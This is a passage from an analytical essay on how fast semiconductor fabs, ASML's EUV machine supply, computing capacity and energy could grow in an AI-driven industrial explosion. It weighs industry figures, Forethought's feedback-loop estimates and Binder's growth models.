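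Wafers spend much of their time in queues, and EmbeddedRelated describes a trade-off between a fab's output and its cycle time, which is how long a wafer takes to get through. The simplest queueing model has one machine and random arrivals. If a step takes time t and the machine is busy for a share u of the time, the average wafer needs

T = t / (1 − u)

from joining the queue to leaving the machine. When the machine is busy 80% of the time, T is five times t. At 95%, it is 20 times t. Queues in real fabs are shorter because several machines can share one, but pushing expensive equipment close to its limit still makes every wafer slower.

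A long cycle time doesn't by itself limit output. Once its production line is full, a fab that starts 10,000 wafers a week finishes about 10,000 a week, whether each takes 12 weeks or 20. But a longer cycle time does delay a new fab's first chips, and it makes engineers wait longer to see whether a change has worked.

### What people still do

Some of the remaining work is simple handling. Even in modern fabs, people unpack products and move materials between floors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*. In older fabs, they also push wafer containers on carts.

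Maintenance takes much more skill. The gas in an etching machine, for example, wears away some parts of the chamber and leaves deposits on others. Technicians open the chamber, clean it, replace the worn parts, reseal it and run test wafers before production restarts. Natalie Shim reported for the chip-equipment trade body SEMI in April 2026 that routine maintenance still relies heavily on manual work (*SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation*). More than 97% of parts logistics is unsuitable for robots.

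In 2025 SEMI and its partners surveyed 79 people at companies including Intel, Samsung and SK hynix. On average they expected automated maintenance to take 8.23 years, according to Asia Business Daily's *반도체 업계 "자동화 8년 걸린다…공정 로봇 도입, PM 표준화부터 이뤄져야*. Shim blames a lack of standards rather than technology, since every toolmaker arranges its machines and data differently. But SEMI writes standards, so it has an interest in this explanation, and the difficulty robots have with cables and hidden parts is a technical problem. The survey is also not much of a guide to what would happen after AGI, because a robot that could learn an unfamiliar machine as a technician does would have less need for standard designs.

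Fab managers spend 40% to 70% of their time on unexpected equipment failures, according to SEMI. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* estimates that automatic checks after a failure cut downtime by 30%, or about 15 hours. That implies a typical failure now stops a machine for about 50 hours, much of which people spend finding the cause and making sure the machine is safe to use again.

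Engineers also have to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. A common simple model is

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The table uses a chip of 8 square centimetres, about as large as AI processors get, and 60 chips per wafer.

| Defects per square centimetre | Yield | Good chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 1 |
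| 0.2 | 20% | 12 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 27 |
| 0.05 | 67% | 40 |

Cutting defects from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise output about 25-fold with the same machines. The real gain is smaller because designers include spare circuits and companies can sell chips with some sections switched off. A new process still starts with many defects, and engineers have to trace each type to one of hundreds of steps.

AI could analyse the measurements faster, but the wafers would still have to be made first. If a wafer takes 16 weeks, engineers can complete only about three full trials a year when each trial builds on the last. They save time by running many trials at once and by testing short sections of the process separately. Even so, McKinsey says reviewing a process change traditionally takes 9 to 12 months, and expects generative AI to cut the approval time by up to 20%.

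Building a fab involves far more manual work than running one. Crews lay vibration-resistant floors, install air filters and connect pipes for very pure water and toxic gases. Engineers from the toolmakers then install and calibrate hundreds of machines. A new fab takes 18 to 24 months to build on average, according to SIA's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022).

Building a chip factory, or fab, took about 19 months in Japan, 20 in South Korea, 22 in Taiwan, 23 in China and 24 in the United States, according to John VerWey's 2021 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which compared fabs built between 1990 and 2020. Recent projects have taken longer. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC started building its first Arizona fab in April 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024, about three and a half years later. Its first fab in Japan, which makes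 less advanced chips, took a little over two and a half years.

### Why removing the operators would save little

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors. In 2024 it had more than 80,000 employees and sales of about $90 billion. If the average employee cost $100,000 a year, pay would be about 9% of sales. TSMC spent more than three times as much, about $30 billion, on buildings and equipment.

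The proportions are similar at a single site. In 2024 TSMC planned to spend more than $65 billion on three fabs in Arizona and employ about 6,000 people there, or more than $10 million of capital per job. Spread over eight years, that capital costs about $8 billion a year. Assuming each employee costs $150,000 a year, the staff would cost $0.9 billion a year. If all their work were free, the combined cost would fall by about a tenth, and by less if the total also included power and materials.

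Many of those 6,000 people would be engineers and technicians, so replacing only the operators would save even less. McKinsey also expects small savings in maintenance, where language models would raise labour productivity by up to 35% but lower the cash cost of each mask layer by no more than 3%.

Much of the $65 billion pays for human work. TSMC expected the Arizona project to create more than 20,000 construction jobs, over three times the number of permanent jobs, and the price of every machine includes the wages of the people who designed and assembled it. Full automation could therefore make fabs much cheaper, but most of the saving would come from automating construction sites and the companies that make the machines, and very little from robots that only carry wafers.

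### AI and robots in fabs so far

Chipmakers want more automation partly because they can't build fabs fast enough. The Korea Times (2026) reported that in March 2026 Doh Seung-yong of SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker, said new fabs "take a long time to build and to ramp up". The company is therefore also trying to get more from its existing fabs, and it plans to have an autonomous fab by 2030.

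Software has produced most of the claimed gains. SK hynix says AI has cut the time for tasks such as equipment maintenance and defect analysis by more than 50%, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* (2026). Samsung says its system has cut the time production takes to recover from a fault by about two-thirds, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026). Both companies announced their figures at an Nvidia conference and did not explain how they measured them. Samsung's figure is especially hard to interpret because the same talk included a video of humanoids that the company plans to use later. GSA and Deloitte's *Semiconductor Talent Transformation Study* (2026) says an AI tool that Intel's engineers use to find the causes of faults has reduced downtime.

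Some very large speed-ups affect only a small part of the schedule. Nvidia, TSMC and the software company Synopsys have made certain mask calculations 40 to 60 times faster, but Wang points out that this doesn't make the lithography machines or the wafers move any faster. If a calculation took two weeks, a 50-fold speed-up would save almost two weeks per set of masks, but the wafers would still need 14 to 20 weeks. McKinsey expects AI to raise equipment throughput by 3% to 5%, but speeding up a machine increases a fab's output only if that machine was a bottleneck.

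McKinsey also reports that AI scheduling cut two months, or 10%, from the construction of one North American fab. That is a useful gain at an important stage, but the figure comes from a single project and from a firm that sells advice on such projects. Semiconductor Engineering's *Building the Core Pillars for AI in Semiconductors* (2026) reports that more than 70% of AI initiatives at chipmakers stall, mainly because of scattered data, old systems and poor organisation.

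Robots have done more inspection than repair. Two four-legged Spot robots made more than 90,000 inspections at GlobalFoundries' Singapore site between April and November 2026 and completed 99% of their missions, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026). The robots collect data that helps engineers predict failures, but people still have to fix the equipment. GlobalFoundries plans to test the Atlas humanoid robot from early 2027. It and Boston Dynamics will first have to work out which tasks suit the robot.

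The toolmaker Lam Research already sells a maintenance robot called Dextro, whose arm has interchangeable tools for three tasks. Lam claims that Dextro installs parts more than twice as accurately as a person, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs*. A human operator controls the robot (Price, 2024, *Lam Research Introduces Dextro*), so it makes technicians more precise but doesn't replace them.

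Samsung set up a permanent team for fab robots in September 2026. The team will probably start with maintenance, but it is still defining routes, work areas and parts storage, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*. Reports of the plan give no figures for how often people would have to help the robots, according to Exame's *Não é só o smartphone* (2026).

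STMicroelectronics plans to put more than 100 humanoid robots into its older fabs over the next few years and has shown one loading a wafer carrier. The newest fabs already load carriers with built-in equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe*. The robots would therefore help older fabs catch up but would hardly change the newest ones, which make AI chips.

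### The machines that print the finest patterns

Many of the machines in a fab are harder to make than the fab itself. The hardest to make is the EUV lithography machine, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on AI processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier.

Inside the machine, a powerful laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into plasma, which gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine keeps it in a vacuum and directs it with mirrors instead of lenses. Larry Melvin of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that the machine has six mirrors and that each absorbs roughly 40% of the light. About 5% of the light (0.6⁶) gets past all six. If each mirror absorbed 35% instead, 7.5% would get through, and the wafer would receive about 60% more light.

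The German company Zeiss makes these mirrors. It coats each one with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. Zeiss says that if a mirror were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre. Computer-controlled tools and ion beams do the fine shaping, but specialists have to measure the surface, interpret the result and decide what to correct. Zeiss also had to develop the measuring instruments, which must be at least as precise as the mirrors.

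ASML builds each EUV machine from more than 100,000 parts and has about 5,000 suppliers. Technicians assemble the modules in cleanrooms, align them, route thousands of cables and trace leaks and faults. ASML tests the modules and ships them to the customer, where engineers put the machine together and adjust it again. Assembling and adjusting the newest and largest type at the customer's site has taken roughly 250 engineers about six months. Machines do the repetitive cutting and polishing, so the skilled handwork is mostly alignment, wiring and fault-finding.

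Building EUV lithography machines is probably the hardest part of closure for an economy that wants to make its own AI chips. ASML builds only a few dozen a year and has never built enough to justify a fully automated assembly line. A few thousand people at ASML, Zeiss and other specialised suppliers hold much of the knowledge, which took a long time to acquire. ASML delivered its first trial machines in 2006, and chipmakers did not sell chips made with EUV until 2019.

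AGI could spread this knowledge much faster than people can. A technician may need years to learn to align optics well, but once an AI had learned the skill, every suitable robot could use it. To learn it, the AI would first need access to the companies' records and people willing to demonstrate the work. It would then need practice on real machines, which are scarce and which chipmakers want to keep running.

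An automated economy could also do without EUV for many of its chips. Motor controllers and sensors don't need the smallest transistors, and fabs already use older deep ultraviolet machines for the less demanding layers of advanced chips. Those machines can also print some finer patterns if the fab splits a layer into two or four exposures. But each extra exposure adds processing steps, so every wafer needs more machine time and is more likely to end up with a defect.

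## How fast chip output and computing capacity could grow

Computing capacity depends on how many wafers fabs process for AI, how many good chips they get from each wafer, how much each chip can calculate, and how long its owner keeps it running. Capacity has roughly tripled every year since 2022. Much of that growth came from chipmakers shifting production from phones and personal computers to AI, which they can do only once.

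### Where recent growth came from

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. By the end of 2025 it equalled the capacity of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips.

Faster chips explain only part of this. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026, Dylan Patel of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis compared two Nvidia chips in 16-bit arithmetic. The A100, from 2020, performs 312 trillion calculations per second, and Rubin, from 2026, performs about 5,000 trillion, or 16 times as many. Rubin joins two large pieces of silicon in one package, while the A100 has only one, so performance per piece rose about eightfold. That is a doubling every two years, or 41% a year. The comparison leaves out the speed chips have gained by using numbers with fewer bits.

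The number of chips per wafer has hardly changed. AI processors are already close to the largest size a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so about 60 fit on a wafer, and the yield can't exceed 100%. How long chips stay in service also has little effect on total capacity at present. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, chips more than five years old provide less than 1% of it, even if none are retired.

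The rest of the growth must come from wafers. If performance per piece of silicon rises 1.4-fold a year and capacity rises 3.3-fold, the amount of silicon in AI chips must grow about 2.3-fold a year. TSMC's total output grew only 7% a year between 2019 and 2025, from about 10 million wafers of all kinds to about 15 million. AI got its wafers mainly by taking a larger share of that output. Patel says phones and personal computers used to account for most of the chip industry, but Nvidia is now TSMC's largest customer.

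### Three feedback loops

When AI can no longer take wafers from other products, its computing capacity will have to grow through better chips and more fabs. AI itself could speed up both. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data that go into the next AI.
- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the better chips run better AI.
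- In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials and build and run the fabs, and the extra chips run more AI.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt fabs and make the new chips | 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | Years to build fabs | 80% | 10⁵ |

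The last column measures effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. If a new algorithm gets the same result with a tenth of the calculations, effective compute rises tenfold.

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip research, and finally chip production. Chip research would come after software research because its experiments need physical equipment and specialists pass on much of their knowledge without writing it down. Chip production would come last because it needs capable robots. In a full-stack intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates only once all three feedback loops are running.

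A feedback loop accelerates if doubling its input more than doubles its output. If doubling research effort raised the efficiency of AI software by a factor of 2.3, the same chips could run 2.3 times as many AI researchers, and the next doubling would take less time. If the factor were only 1.7, each doubling would take longer than the last. Forethought's central estimate for software is 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of effort, which is the factor of 2.3, but its range runs from 0.4 to 3.6 doublings, so it gives only even odds of acceleration.

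The evidence is more favourable for chip technology. Historically, each doubling of total spending on hardware research led to roughly five doublings in calculations per dollar. AI would have a smaller effect because it would add thinking without adding laboratories, but chip technology would still pass the test even if most of that gain were lost.

Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chip fabs, or more than twice as many if the robots also improve. This holds if all other inputs double too, including EUV machines. They all would if robots ran the whole supply chain, but until then one slow supplier is enough to keep chip output from doubling.

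Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 90% with all three loops together. These percentages are rough judgements that exclude the effects of regulation and conflict.

Even a full-stack explosion could start slowly. In Forethought's gradual scenario, AI improves at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 while companies wait for fabs. Later, effective compute doubles within months. In two other scenarios, rapid software improvement comes first. In one, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and the supply of chips then limits AI progress. In the other, software improves at least a millionfold and produces technology that shortens the delays in fabs before the software gains run out.

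Forethought finds it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day. Its evidence about chip production is that fruit flies, and therefore their brains, can double in number within days. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software as a chip can, as Forethought acknowledges, so flies are weak evidence about fabs.

### How far each loop could run

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates the limit for software by comparing a future model that takes 10²⁹ calculations to train with a person, whose brain performs about 10²⁴ during a lifetime of learning. If the two were equally capable, software could improve by a factor of 10⁵ before matching the brain's efficiency. Better data and algorithms than the brain's might multiply that by another 10⁴ to 10¹². The total is 10⁹ to 10¹⁷, a range so wide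 that its midpoint of 10¹³ is little more than a placeholder. That midpoint is slightly above the figure in Forethought's later essay.

The limit for chip technology has a firmer basis in physics. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. If each calculation erases about ten bits, a chip could perform 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³, so efficiency could rise about 3-million-fold. Epoch AI estimates that chips of the present kind could improve only about 200-fold. At 40% a year, that improvement would take 16 years.

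Chip production could grow until it ran out of energy. Davidson and colleagues start with AI using 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and suppose that its share could rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could raise total energy capture another 3,000 times, for a combined 300,000-fold increase in the energy available to AI. Collecting all the sun's output in space would multiply that by another billion.

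Their starting point is already out of date. Patel estimates that the new AI chips of 2026 will draw 20 to 30 gigawatts (GW), and 25 GW running continuously is about 0.7% of the world's electricity. But the correction matters little, because growing by a factor of 300,000 takes 18 doublings, which would take 55 years if chip production doubled every three years. For the next decade or two, how fast chipmakers can expand matters far more than the physical limit.

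### What ASML's deliveries allow

The supply of the most advanced wafers depends on ASML's EUV machines. ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65. It planned to increase capacity by 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. These figures exclude its newest and largest type of machine, which it sells in very small numbers.

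Patel estimates that fabs had 250 to 300 EUV machines in March. The table starts with 275 at the end of 2025 and assumes that fabs retire none of them.

| Year | Machines delivered | Machines in use at the end of the year | Growth in machines in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | 275 | – |
| 2026 | 65 | 340 | 24% |
| 2027 | 85 | 425 | 25% |
| 2028 | 110 | 535 | 26% |

Machine deliveries would rise 2.5-fold in three years, but fabs' output depends on all the machines they own, which would only double in number over about the same time.

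The machines are also getting faster. ASML's current model processes up to 230 wafers an hour, and one due in early 2027 will process 260. A stronger light source could raise the rate from 220 to 330 by 2030, according to Zuhair's *ASML Set to Boost Chip Output 50% by 2030*. Fabs can speed up their existing machines too. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, said that many upgrades consist largely of software and need little downtime (interview published by ASML, 2026). If the average machine also became 10% faster each year, EUV capacity would grow by about 37% a year and double in a little over two years.

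In October ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that the planned increases would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028. ASML might add another dozen machines in 2028, according to KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, but that would raise the number of machines in use by only about 2%. The first part of ASML's expansion in Eindhoven will not open until 2029.

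Patel argued in March that ASML's suppliers could not grow quickly, because they rely on a few specialists and had not planned for such demand. He expected ASML to make just over 100 machines a year by 2030, even with very aggressive expansion. Four months later, ASML was considering making about 110 in 2028 and thought it could do so without new clean rooms, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Fouquet now says Zeiss and the rest of the supply chain are not the limiting factor.

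Fouquet has an interest in reassuring investors, and ASML has not yet built those machines. But a forecast that looked aggressive in March had become a company plan by July, which is a reason to be cautious about treating the supply of EUV machines as a fixed limit. TSMC, ASML's biggest customer, also said in July that it did not expect equipment to hold back its expansion.

### How many machines a gigawatt needs

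AI companies usually state their plans in gigawatts, the power that a data centre's chips draw. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimated that making 1 GW of Rubin chips each year ties up about 3.5 EUV machines. His calculation starts with the wafers:

- 55,000 wafers made with the 3-nanometre process
- 6,000 made with the older 5-nanometre process
- 170,000 memory wafers

Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. Patel assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time, so it makes 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 = 591,000 passes a year. At that rate, 2 million passes would take 3.4 machines a year.

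The weakest assumption is the speed of 75 wafers an hour. At ASML's rated speed of 230, a machine would make 1.8 million passes a year, and 1 GW would need only 1.1 machines. The real speed must be below 230, because ASML rates its machines at a lower dose of light than many advanced layers need, and many of the world's machines are older, slower models. But Patel doesn't say how he arrived at 75.

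AI's share of today's production offers a rough check on the two estimates. Fabs had about 300 machines in use on average in 2026. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, these could support 86 GW of AI chips a year, and the actual 20 to 30 GW would take up about 30% of their time. At 1.1 machines per gigawatt, AI would take up only 9%, which would make it hard to explain why AI companies find advanced wafers so scarce, or how Nvidia became TSMC's largest customer. Patel's figure of 3.5 is probably closer to the truth for today's machines, though new ones should do better.

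Patel expects about 700 machines to be in use by 2030, enough to make 200 GW of AI chips a year if fabs used them all for AI. That would be eight times the 2026 figure, with a factor of 2.3 coming from more machines and a factor of 3.5 from AI's larger share of machine time. If AI got half of the machine time, output would reach 100 GW a year, which means doubling every two years.

### Memory, packaging and clean rooms

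Patel says the main shortage in 2026 and 2027 is of clean rooms to put equipment in, especially for memory, and not yet of EUV machines. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. By the time AI had driven up prices, new fabs were two years away, and he expects few before late 2027 or 2028.

Schedules in South Korea, home of the two largest memory makers, are consistent with this. SK hynix aims to start production at its first fab in Yongin in October 2027, and Samsung plans to open its first there in 2029, according to The Korea Times' *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026). Equipment for such fabs usually arrives 18 months to two years after the order. SK hynix and Micron have said the memory shortage will last until 2028 or even 2030, according to van Gerven's *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*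 (2026).

High-bandwidth memory makes the shortage worse, because a wafer of it stores only a quarter to a third as much data as a wafer of ordinary memory. AI chips could use ordinary memory, but they would spend most of their time waiting for data. One stack of high-bandwidth memory delivers about 2.5 terabytes per second, while ordinary memory along the same length of a processor's edge delivers at most 0.13. Patel adds that customers will not pay for slow AI. That may be true of office work, but a company with a design to check overnight might accept slower AI if nothing faster were available.

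For now, AI companies can still get memory that would otherwise go into other products. Consumer devices account for more than half of memory demand, and Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, projects that smartphone sales will fall from 1.1 billion a year to 500 or 600 million in 2027 as memory prices rise. A decline is plausible because cheap phones have no profit margin to absorb the cost, but a halving would be extraordinary, and SemiAnalysis sells such forecasts.

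Advanced packaging was the main bottleneck on chip output a few years ago. It is much simpler than making wafers, and TSMC set out to double its packaging capacity in both 2024 and 2025. Packaging may run short again, but a shortage is unlikely to last long because the industry can double capacity in a year.

### Musk's Terafab

Elon Musk has complained that chipmakers are not willing to expand as fast as his companies need. In response, he plans to build Terafab, a fab that would process a million wafers a month, more than any existing fab. Intel had joined the project by April 2026.

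Patel thinks Musk could build the clean rooms in a year or two. He is much more doubtful about the manufacturing process, which TSMC, Intel and Samsung have refined over decades and which only TSMC does really well. He also rejects Musk's suggestion that the fab could be less clean than others, since a modern fab replaces its air every three seconds to keep particles out.

Equipment is also a problem for Terafab. A million wafers a month is 12 million a year, equal to four-fifths of TSMC's 2025 shipments. If all were 3-nanometre wafers with 20 EUV passes each, they would need 240 million passes a year. That would take about 400 machines at Patel's speed, or 130 at the rated speed. ASML plans to deliver about 260 EUV machines to all its customers from 2026 to 2028, and by July it had orders for nearly all of its 2027 machines. Terafab could reach its target much sooner with older processes,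 but a fab making only advanced wafers has to wait for ASML's machines.

### What long construction times would cost

Even if robots built the fabs, each new fab would take time to produce its first chips. If capital produces 80% of its own value each year, then under the formula for construction lags, a two-year lag cuts growth from 0.80 to 0.38 per year, so capital doubles every 1.8 years.

A two-year lag is slightly pessimistic for a fab. If construction takes two years and spending is even, the average dollar is spent one year before the fab is finished, and the first wafers take about another half a year to become finished processors. A lag of 18 months gives a growth rate of 0.42 per year and a doubling time of 1.6 years.

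The table shows how much chip output would grow in five years at three speeds. The last column assumes that chip performance also keeps doubling every two years.

| Doubling time of chip output | Growth in number of chips | Growth in computing capacity made per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32-fold | 181-fold |
| 2 years | 5.7-fold | 32-fold |
| 3 years | 3.2-fold | 18-fold |

The planned supply of EUV machines roughly matches the bottom row, or something closer to the middle row if the machines also become faster. Fully automated fabs that take a long time to build would do slightly better than the middle row. Reaching the top row would require a whole supply chain that could copy itself in a year.

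All three rows show slower growth than the recent trend of 3.3-fold a year, which would increase capacity about 390-fold in five years. Even if the number of chips doubled every year, growth in computing capacity would slow once no more wafers could be shifted from other products to AI.

Finer chips perform better but need more lithography, so a fab with a fixed set of EUV machines would make fewer wafers each time it moved to a more demanding process. Patel says lithography's share of a wafer's cost has risen from 17% around 2014 to about 30%. In the 2030s, memory manufacturers hope to stack memory cells in many layers on one chip, which may let them store far more data per EUV pass.

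### Would chips hold back everything else?

A commenter on the first part of Binder's series had expected leading-edge chips to be the main bottleneck to doubling all physical capital each year. The commenter suspected that chips might hold back growth by about the fourth doubling, but did not think they would prevent fast growth altogether.

Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, even if computing turns out to be expensive, and that the industry can make up for long lead times by building more capacity.

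His argument about lead times is sound for an industry that can expand in many places at once. If the economy grows at 0.59 per year and a fab takes two years to start working, companies have to begin 3.3 times as much new capacity as if fabs opened immediately, because demand will have grown by that factor when the fabs open (e^(0.59 × 2) ≈ 3.3). An economy can afford to triple its investment in a small industry.

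It does not work for a sole supplier. If ASML can increase the number of EUV machines by only 25% a year, tripling the number of fabs would leave them mostly empty. The machines' small share of the total cost doesn't help either. By Patel's figures, the EUV machines behind 1 GW of AI chips cost $1.2 billion and the finished data centre costs about $50 billion, so tripling ASML's prices would make the data centre only about 5% more expensive. Buyers would willingly pay that, and the profits would give ASML a strong reason to expand, but it could not instantly get more people who know how to polish and measure the mirrors. Binder accepted that a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of the larger industries in his tables.

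How much a limited supply of EUV machines would slow growth depends on whether chips keep improving. At a continuous growth rate of 0.59 per year, the economy would grow 19-fold in five years, while the number of EUV machines would grow about threefold at the planned rate. With technology fixed, as Binder assumes, the economy would have only a sixth as many advanced chips per unit of output as at the start, and his model would need either far more chips or a substitute for them. But if chip performance kept doubling every two years, new computing capacity would grow 18-fold, almost as much as the economy. Binder is therefore probably right that chips would not stop an industrial explosion in its first years, but mainly because of technical progress, which his calculation leaves out.

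Another reader asked whether Binder was treating advanced and ordinary chips as the same. The distinction matters because fabs can make even AI processors without EUV, using deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and the A100's 7-nanometre process.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host suggested doing this if EUV machines ran short. He pointed out that Nvidia's B100 is only about three times as fast as the A100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and that part of the gain comes from better design. Patel replied that raw speed is misleading because large AI models run on hundreds of chips at once. Data moves about ten times more slowly between chips in a rack than within one chip, and more slowly still between racks. Each older chip has less computing power, so more of the data has to move between chips. He said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips run some large models about 20 times as fast as the previous generation,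 Hopper, though their raw speed is only two or three times as high.

The example partly supports the host, because Patel also says both generations use the same manufacturing process. The 20-fold gain must have come from chip design, networking and packaging, and designers could apply some of those improvements to 7-nanometre chips. Huawei has already put two such chips in one package. Patel agrees that some improvements would carry over but says others would not. He thinks companies might use 7-nanometre chips if computing became valuable enough to justify the extra cost and power.

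Most DUV machines also come from ASML. In 2026 the company plans to ship about 130 of the type that prints the finest DUV patterns. It plans the same 30% increases as for EUV and expects a shortage of these machines too. Patel is confident that Chinese companies will be making such machines from Chinese parts by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, though he calls the number a shot in the dark. An economy that needed chips badly enough could use older processes to expand chip production beyond what the EUV supply allows, but each calculation would use more electricity.

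### How many workers today's chips could replace

Whether chips become a bottleneck also depends on how much computing power it takes to replace a worker. A server with eight H100 chips could replace about 26 workers, assuming Carlsmith's central estimate of 1 PFLOP/s per brain and a realistic allowance for idle time.

The chips that existed at the end of 2025, equivalent to 15 million H100s, would fill 1.9 million such servers and replace 49 million workers. If capacity has kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it reached the equivalent of about 38 million H100s by October 2026, enough to replace about 125 million of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. This would be possible only if an AI could do the work and all the chips were used to run it.

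| Computing needed to match a brain | Workers replaced, end of 2025 | Workers replaced, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 PFLOP/s | 4.9 billion | 12.5 billion |
| 1 PFLOP/s | 49 million | 125 million |
| 100 PFLOP/s | 490,000 | 1.25 million |

The rows cover the range that Carlsmith considers plausible for the computing power needed to match a human brain. At the bottom of that range, the world already has more than enough chips to replace every worker, but at the top it has too few to replace the workforce of a large city. Two years of chip production at the recent pace would change these numbers about 11-fold, which is small compared with the 10,000-fold uncertainty about the brain.

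A robot that works day and night and needs 1 PFLOP/s would use about 1.3 H100s. At that rate, the 10 million humanoids that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for 2030 would need 13 million H100s, fewer than existed at the end of 2025, so gearboxes would run short long before chips did. If each robot needed 100 PFLOP/s, the same 10 million would need 1.3 billion H100s, about 35 times the October 2026 total. Most of the robots would then stand idle until fabs made enough chips or better software reduced the computing each robot needs.

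## Energy, minerals and waste heat

Robots and chips both run on electricity, and power supply is one of the slowest parts of an economy to expand. The first part of *The AI industrial explosion* puts today's American grid at about $7.60 of capital per dollar of yearly output, more than twice the ratio for the economy as a whole. This high ratio and the demand from existing customers are why electricity takes about four years to double in Binder's model.

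### Power for data centres

American data centres used 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to Scientific American, or 21 GW on average. Patel estimates that the AI chips made worldwide in 2026 will need 20 to 30 GW.

Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith put AI's electricity use at 1.5% of the world total in 2024, with recent growth at a continuous rate of 0.15 per year, according to *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper. At that rate, AI's electricity use doubles every 4.6 years. But 1.5% is the usual estimate for all data centres, so AI's own share was probably smaller and has probably grown faster.

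New electricity supply takes longer to arrive than new chips. American power projects that opened in 2023 had typically applied for a grid connection about five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In 2025 makers of large gas turbines were quoting delivery dates around 2030, and large transformers took two to four years to arrive. Texas paused approvals for data centres in August 2026.

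The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* argues that the United States could technically build all the gas wells, pipelines and power plants it needs, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. The queue for turbines suggests that scarce equipment is also an obstacle.

### How long fossil fuels would last

Binder's growth rate of 0.79 per year, before resource costs, assumes the economy can keep burning fossil fuels as it grows. Oil would run short first. According to *The AI industrial explosion*, the world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover another 1,500 billion. Roughly 500 billion of the barrels already used went into making today's buildings, machines and infrastructure.

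Quadrupling today's capital would mean building three more sets of it, which would take all 1,500 billion barrels of oil that remain. Vehicles and chemical plants would also use oil during the construction. Including that use, Binder puts the total for the first extra set at 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. If each later set needed as much, the oil would run out when the economy was about 2.5 to 3 times its present size.

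A reader objected that building new capital relies less on oil than on other fossil fuels, and that companies already make oil from gas and coal. Binder replied that his limit applies only to today's production methods and that there are plenty of substitutes.

Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times larger. Recoverable coal exceeds 10,000 billion tonnes, about 25 times as much as people have ever mined, so climate change would limit its use long before supplies ran out. Fossil fuels now release about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and each trillion tonnes warms the planet by roughly 0.45 °C. An economy eight times as large, burning the same mix of fuels, would warm the planet by 1 °C about every seven years.

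### Growing on solar or nuclear power

Binder estimates how giving up fossil fuels would affect growth by removing them from the input-output tables and building the whole grid from a single technology. He divides the cost of each power source among the industries that supply it, so solar panels come from electronics and wind towers from metals. The growth rates assume that plants run around the clock and don't account for construction delays.

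| Power source | Growth per year at 2023 costs | Doubling time | Growth per year at projected 2030 costs | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 14 months | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Wind | 0.57 | 15 months | 0.65 | 13 months |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 17 months | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 | 22 months | 0.45 | 18 months |

Solar or wind power without storage could not keep factories running around the clock, so the last two rows are the useful ones. In his August 2026 article, Binder describes doubling times at today's costs as "closer to two years than one". Before counting construction lags, this holds for solar with batteries but not quite for nuclear power. Adding the lags he assumes elsewhere would lengthen the doubling times at 2023 costs to roughly 25 months for solar with batteries and 20 months for nuclear, though nuclear plants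 usually take much longer to build than he assumes.

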